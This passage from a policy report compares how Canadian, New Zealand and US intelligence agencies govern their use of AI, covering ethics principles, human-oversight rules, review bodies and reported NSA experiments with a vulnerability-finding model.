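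### Canada's strategy

In its AI strategy, Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) committed to developing new capabilities with AI, championing responsible and secure AI, and countering adversaries who use AI against Canada. CSE published the strategy in the year to March 2025, according to its *CSE Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025). Although CSE wrote the strategy mainly as a plan for its own staff, it described two working systems there in more detail than ASD had given for any of its own.

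One CSE classifier looks for previously unseen malware on government networks. Foreign states often write malware for a particular target, and standard antivirus products may not recognise it. The classifier quarantines suspicious files for later analysis. There are too many for people to examine them all, so CSE also compares the classifier's results with those of commercial antivirus tools. If one of those tools later labels the same file as malware, CSE knows the classifier was right and can use the case to improve it.

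This test is sensible, but it works worst on the most important files. If the classifier flags a file that the antivirus tool never does, the file may be a false alarm, or it may be malware made only for Canada, which the antivirus company has never seen. CSE built its classifier to catch such malware, and only a closer examination could distinguish it from a false alarm. The comparison also cannot reveal malware that both systems miss.

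The other system translates foreign messages so that analysts can search and read them. CSE receives signals in hundreds of languages and said that its translation models often outperformed those of leading AI laboratories, though it gave no test results. Its linguists check a translation before anyone uses it in a report or a decision, which protects against acting on a bad translation but does less to help when a message is translated so badly that analysts' searches never find it.

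CSE called human control one of its most effective safeguards, but stated the rule in different ways. In one passage, an expert must remain responsible for AI outputs that support decisions "wherever appropriate". Its AI ethics principles require an expert to validate such outputs and list no exceptions. CSE's glossary defines a human-in-the-loop system as one that "requires human interaction before effecting an outcome". The malware classifier does not fit that definition, because it quarantines a file before anyone looks at it. This automation is defensible because quarantine is easy to reverse and delay could do harm, but the principles as written do not allow for it.

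Communications Security Establishment Canada also requires that analysts always know whether an algorithm generated the data in front of them, and that they can trace any additions back to their source. An analyst reading a machine-written summary could then go back to the original messages. This rule addresses the problem of how far analysts depend on the software, which GCHQ's 2021 paper left open. An inspector could test it more easily than most of the commitments in these agencies' papers.

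The rest of CSE's governance was unfinished. CSE planned a Responsible AI Toolkit to promote "fairness, empowerment, accountability and transparency", terms that closely match the headings GCHQ used in 2021. A new risk process would assess each proposed use of AI, including whether CSE had the authority for it. CSE was also considering a central body to coordinate the work. The agency's goals included quicker triage, wider use of generative AI (which produces text, images or code), and exploring how AI could support foreign cyber operations. ASD had not said anything comparable about its offensive work.

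CSE promised to revise the strategy periodically, and parts of it already need revision. CSE wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were not designed to reason and had "no concept of numeracy", but leading models now solve research problems in mathematics.

### Reviews of Canada's agencies

CSE reports that in the year to March 2025 it contributed to 25 external reviews and reports and answered 412 questions from reviewers. It also recorded 141 operational compliance incidents, 119 of which involved information related to Canadians. These figures do not show how many incidents involved AI. CSE issued 3,385 foreign intelligence reports that year and nearly 4,000 the next, according to *Annual defence report says federal agency issued 4K foreign intel briefs* (Khan, 2026), but a count of reports cannot show how much AI contributed.

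Better evidence may come from the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which examines CSE's conduct from outside. Bronskill (2026) reported in *Canada's spy watchdog to review security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* that NSIRA is studying how the security agencies define, use and oversee AI. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025, about a year after CSE's strategy.

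The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which works against espionage and terrorism, appears to be at an earlier stage. It planned a pilot for early 2026 to test a chatbot-style tool and the use of AI to transcribe audio, translate material and examine documents, according to FIPA's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security*.

### New Zealand

The fullest public account of AI at the GCSB and the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), the country's domestic security agency, is a three-page summary of a classified report on both agencies. Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees them, wrote the report and released the summary in June 2026.

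Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, found that both agencies had been cautious. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as triaging large or complex data for people to analyse. Triage still affects which material people read before they decide, so this finding has the same limit as the promises elsewhere. The summary does not name any system or discuss automated cyber defence.

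New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 does not expressly mention AI, so whether an agency can lawfully use AI depends on what it does with it. An agency can test a tool on dummy data without authorisation. It needs a warrant for covert surveillance in a private place, but the warrant authorises the intrusion rather than the use of AI. GCHQ has praised British law for being similarly neutral about technology. Both laws leave a gap when new software can extract more information from the same surveillance.

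The two agencies have not signed New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, under which government bodies promise to be open about their algorithms, consult the people affected and give them a way to challenge decisions. Horsley accepted that the charter suits bodies that work in the open, and found that the agencies' policies reasonably matched its principles as far as practicable. But it is very hard for agencies that work in secret to consult the people affected or let them challenge decisions.

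Horsley also found that the agencies' guidance on AI was scattered across their document systems and that some documents did not explain the risks well enough. The agencies have set up a group of technical, legal and other specialists to write an AI risk framework and create a central list of the systems in use, much like the catalogue ASD planned in 2023. Horsley wanted each tool to have one up-to-date record that staff and overseers could find. His criticisms were more specific than Jessup's, perhaps because he examined the agencies' policies and documents, while Jessup relied mainly on written questions.

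By June 2026 the risk framework had not appeared. Horsley thought it would be useful for the specialist group to determine which applications might approach or exceed the agencies' limits on acceptable risk, and said he would look at the framework with this in mind. He had also begun discussing with both agencies how to build independent oversight into their AI systems while adoption was still early.

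## The United States: the 2020 principles and the NSA's statements up to 2026

The main American text on AI ethics covers the whole US intelligence community, eighteen agencies including the NSA and the CIA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, released it on 23 July 2020, seven months before GCHQ's paper. It consists of a page of principles and a longer ethics framework. Data scientists and privacy and civil liberties officers worked together on the framework, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020).

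### Six principles and a set of questions

The Intelligence Community committed itself to six principles:

1. Respect the law and act with integrity, which includes respecting human dignity, rights and freedoms.
2. Be transparent about AI within the bounds of security, and make clear who is accountable for it.
3. Be objective and equitable, by taking steps to identify and reduce bias.
4. Keep AI "human-centered", by applying human judgement to what the technology suggests.
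5. Make AI secure, resilient, reliable and accurate.
6. Draw on advances in science and technology from both the public and private sectors.

The US principle on human judgement is looser than GCHQ's rule that AI does not make decisions about individuals. The US principle applies "especially" when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. Foreigners abroad, whose communications the NSA is tasked with collecting, generally do not hold US constitutional rights.

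The principles added little to what the law already required when ODNI released them. They are "general norms" for agencies to follow and do not change any law, executive order or policy.

The Intelligence Community (2020) described the accompanying framework as a guide and "not a checklist". Most of it is questions for staff who build, buy or use AI. Staff should ask how false positives and false negatives would affect the people under analysis. They should ask at what points, "if any", a person must take part in a decision, whether that person knows they are accountable, and how adding a person might introduce new biases. They should also ask whether the official who receives complaints about a system has the authority to stop it.

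These are good questions, and some would expose the problem of false alarms in triage. But the framework sets no acceptable error rate, and a team could answer that no human is required at any point. The framework is firmer on testing, stating that every system "must" be tested for accuracy before use.

According to the framework, the agencies deliberately introduce some bias by choosing data and designing models to focus on foreign targets and limit what they collect about Americans. They therefore aim to reduce only "undesired bias", meaning bias that could weaken analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties.

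### The rules of 2023 to 2025

In December 2023, Congress used a defence law to require the intelligence community to set minimum guidelines for the performance of AI models and to document the data used to train them, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The U.S. Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* also requires minimum documentation for tools that agencies buy from other organisations. Because these duties are in statute, a president cannot cancel them by memorandum.

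President Biden went further on 24 October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 and a companion framework. That framework, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use AI to profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not remove a person from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

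Several of these bans were narrow. An agency could track a protester without breaking the ban on profiling if it had any other reason to do so. The ban on intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs applied only to reports without a sufficient warning to readers. An agency could therefore issue a report that no analyst had written, as long as it labelled it and applied extra safeguards. The Canadian agency's principles, by contrast, require an expert to validate AI outputs that support decisions.

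The extra safeguards applied to "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or job. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, compare its accuracy across demographic groups where relevant, and train operators not to rely on it too much. An agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. The questions that IPCO's panel later published in Britain include no such rule.

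It is less clear whether triage counted as high-impact. The general definition covered AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a risky decision. An agency could argue that software which only sorts messages doesn't meet this definition, because an analyst reads the flagged messages and decides. But if the software strongly influenced who was classified as a suspect, the framework presumed that it was high-impact.

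An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for instance if the safeguard created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each year, the director of national intelligence had to publish the number of waivers across the intelligence community. That figure would have given outsiders a rare way to measure how often the agencies waived their safeguards.

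Three days before Biden left office in January 2025, his director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, signed a directive that gave the 2020 principles more force. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies to follow the community's guidance on AI ethics as a minimum safeguard, and names the 2020 principles and framework as examples. It also requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and enter each model in a central registry. Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

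### When using a model counts as collecting data

General-purpose models created a legal problem for the agencies. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, and guidelines approved by the Attorney General limit how they collect, keep and share information about Americans. Companies train commercial models on large amounts of text, some of it about Americans. If buying a model counted as collecting that text, these limits would largely prevent the agencies from buying one.

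The Intelligence Community (2024) said in interim guidance that acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data, although it may if the agency is able and authorised to extract that data in its original form and intends to do so. The guidance treats the model's output differently. For example, if an analyst asks a chatbot about an American and saves or uses an address it returns that the agency doesn't already hold, the agency has presumptively collected the address, and the usual limits apply.

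The guidance is stricter about changing a model. If an agency trains a model further on intelligence it has collected, it must follow its existing rules on searching, keeping and sharing that intelligence. Government lawyers were to review the guidance every six months.

In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Feldman, a law student at Yale, objected that these rules suit databases, where staff can find and delete a single record, but not models, which store patterns as numerical weights. He predicted that cautious agencies would stop adapting models themselves and rely on commercial ones that are harder to inspect. He noted that no revision of the guidance had been made public.

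He is right that nobody can delete one person's data from a trained model as they would from a database. But he acknowledges that models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and the agencies take this risk seriously when their own secrets are involved. Under the 2025 directive, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its outputs normally take the highest classification of that data. It would be inconsistent to treat a model as a possible source of leaked secrets but not of leaked personal information. Feldman proposed two reforms. One would relax the rules for models built with privacy protections that others can verify, which avoids this problem. The other would amend the Attorney General's guidelines to distinguish between storing information and learning from it, but personal information could still leak unless the new rules required similar protections.

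### What remained in force after June 2026

President Trump replaced Biden's policy on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance" but did not list that guidance, so readers must partly infer the status of the earlier texts.

| Text | Likely status after 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|
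| Principles and ethics framework, 2020 | Still in force |
| National security framework, October 2024 | Rescinded |
| Interim guidance on foundation models, 2024 | Unclear |
| Intelligence community directive on AI, January 2025 | Still in force, but some of its requirements rely on rescinded texts |

"Associated guidance" almost certainly includes the 2024 framework, because the Biden White House wrote the framework to fulfil a section of the rescinded memorandum. The 2020 principles came four years before that memorandum and did not depend on it.

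The 2025 directive is based on statutes and on Executive Order 12333, which Trump did not rescind. ODNI also amended the directive to reflect his orders ending diversity programmes, which suggests his administration meant to keep it. But the directive requires impact assessments and risk management that follow Biden's memorandum and framework, and agencies may no longer know which standards to apply.

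The status of the interim guidance is the hardest to determine, because its reviews were tied to Biden's memorandum but it interprets older rules that still apply. If Trump did rescind the guidance, agencies must again decide for themselves when a model's answer counts as collection.

Trump ordered officials to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether they met the deadline, and he did not require them to publish the policy. A classified annex to the memorandum was due the same day.

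The memorandum is much less detailed than the framework it replaced. It forbids the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties and Americans' privacy. But it does not list high-impact uses or require agencies to publish how many waivers they grant. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An agency could meet that standard by correcting the software after it had acted, without anyone approving the action first.

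The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also described the memorandum as part of an effort to speed up the use of AI in national security. Trump's stated policy is indeed to accelerate adoption. He argued that earlier governments had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and that rival states were using AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

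### "Super Intelligence"

The intelligence community's website now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the older term. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that it also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term.

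The change appears to be in name only. The Intelligence Community index lists the 2020 principles, the ethics framework, the 2024 national security framework and the interim guidance under "SI" titles. An earlier copy listed the same four under "AI" titles. The new titles do not prove that the 2024 framework is still in force, because staff may have updated them without considering each document's legal status.

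The new term could also mislead readers about what the agencies use. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities. In a federal document, it may now refer to an ordinary program that sorts messages.

### What NSA officials have said

What the NSA has said publicly about its own AI comes mostly from its officials' remarks. In September 2024 Vinh Nguyen, then its chief responsible AI officer, appeared on the agency's podcast to discuss its AI research and the uses it had already found for AI, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* page. Most of the other AI items on that page are security advice for other organisations.

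Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd gave a longer account when he was the nominee for NSA director, in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. He wrote that the NSA had worked on AI for more than six decades, beginning with pattern recognition in encrypted data. He said AI could now find threats that human analysis alone would miss and help cyber defenders respond in real time. Rudd did not yet work at the agency and presented its history as his "understanding", so his answers are better evidence of his plans than of its current systems.

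In late August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference near Washington, "We want access to all the models." He confirmed that the agency was talking to the companies that build frontier models, but did not name them or say which models the agency used. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security purposes. These arrangements differ in how much the company can see and control.

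Kosiba also said that the NSA's use of AI would "always require that human to double-, triple-check" that it complied with the law. This promise concerns legality, so an analyst could confirm that the NSA was allowed to examine a message without checking whether the model had interpreted it correctly. Kosiba addressed analysis separately, saying that AI should help analysts but could not replace their creative thinking, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

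The promise to check results two or three times is also hard to reconcile with the scale of the NSA's work. In September David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at "how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reported that he expected AI to soon help analysts evaluate scattered information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks. If people checked every result two or three times, much of the time saved would be lost. The NSA could check only a sample of results, or only those that analysts use in reports, but neither official said how the checks would work.

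### Mythos

Journalists have reported more specific uses than the NSA has confirmed. In August 2026 *The New York Times* reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld the first version from public release because of the danger of misuse. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and was evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

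Finding a weakness in a foreign network is a step towards breaking into it to spy or cause damage, so the reported evaluation is much closer to offensive work than anything Kosiba or Imbordino described. It would not automatically have counted as high-impact under the 2024 framework, which named only certain kinds of malicious software, such as programs that let AI rewrite code in risky ways without human oversight.

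On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the NSA could no longer use the newest version of Mythos. The restrictions resulted from a dispute over export controls between Anthropic and the administration, which later lifted them. Anthropic was also in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon over its limits on military uses of its models, although the NSA had obtained exemptions.

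Less than three weeks before the report, Trump had ordered agencies to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system they depended on. That order would not have prevented the June interruption, because the government imposed the restrictions.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 may give the NSA another route to new models. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and the NSA decides which models qualify. The NSA must also run classified tests of those abilities, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains. Companies can decline, and it is unclear from Kosiba's remarks whether any had begun to provide early access. Permission to test a model also may not include permission to use it in operations.

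### Who checks the NSA's AI

When ODNI released the principles in 2020, its civil liberties protection officer, Ben Huebner, invited public comment but said that officials could describe some of their work only "in general terms". According to Breaking Defense (2020), the agencies would probably be held to account for their AI mainly through internal legal reviews and classified assessments by inspectors general.

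The later rules also rely heavily on internal checks. Under the 2025 directive, each agency audits its own AI, and its staff must be able to verify the results. ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer reports on AI oversight to the director of national intelligence at least once a year. That officer also sees any waivers the agencies grant, but the directive does not require ODNI to publish them.

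Congress can question the NSA in secret, and Rudd accepted a duty to keep Congress's intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". But he deferred to the agency's existing leaders on one of the most disputed questions about its compliance. Senators had asked what would happen if the NSA needed a court order before searching for Americans' information in data collected under Section 702, a law that allows it to intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The question matters for AI because a model connected to that data could make such searches faster and easier.

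People can also sue agencies under some of the older laws. Feldman notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which contains Section 702, and the Privacy Act allow such claims, while Executive Order 12333 does not. Biden's framework and Trump's memorandum each state that they create no rights enforceable in court. Someone suing over harm from the NSA's use of AI would therefore have to show that the agency broke one of the older laws, even if it had also ignored its own AI rules.
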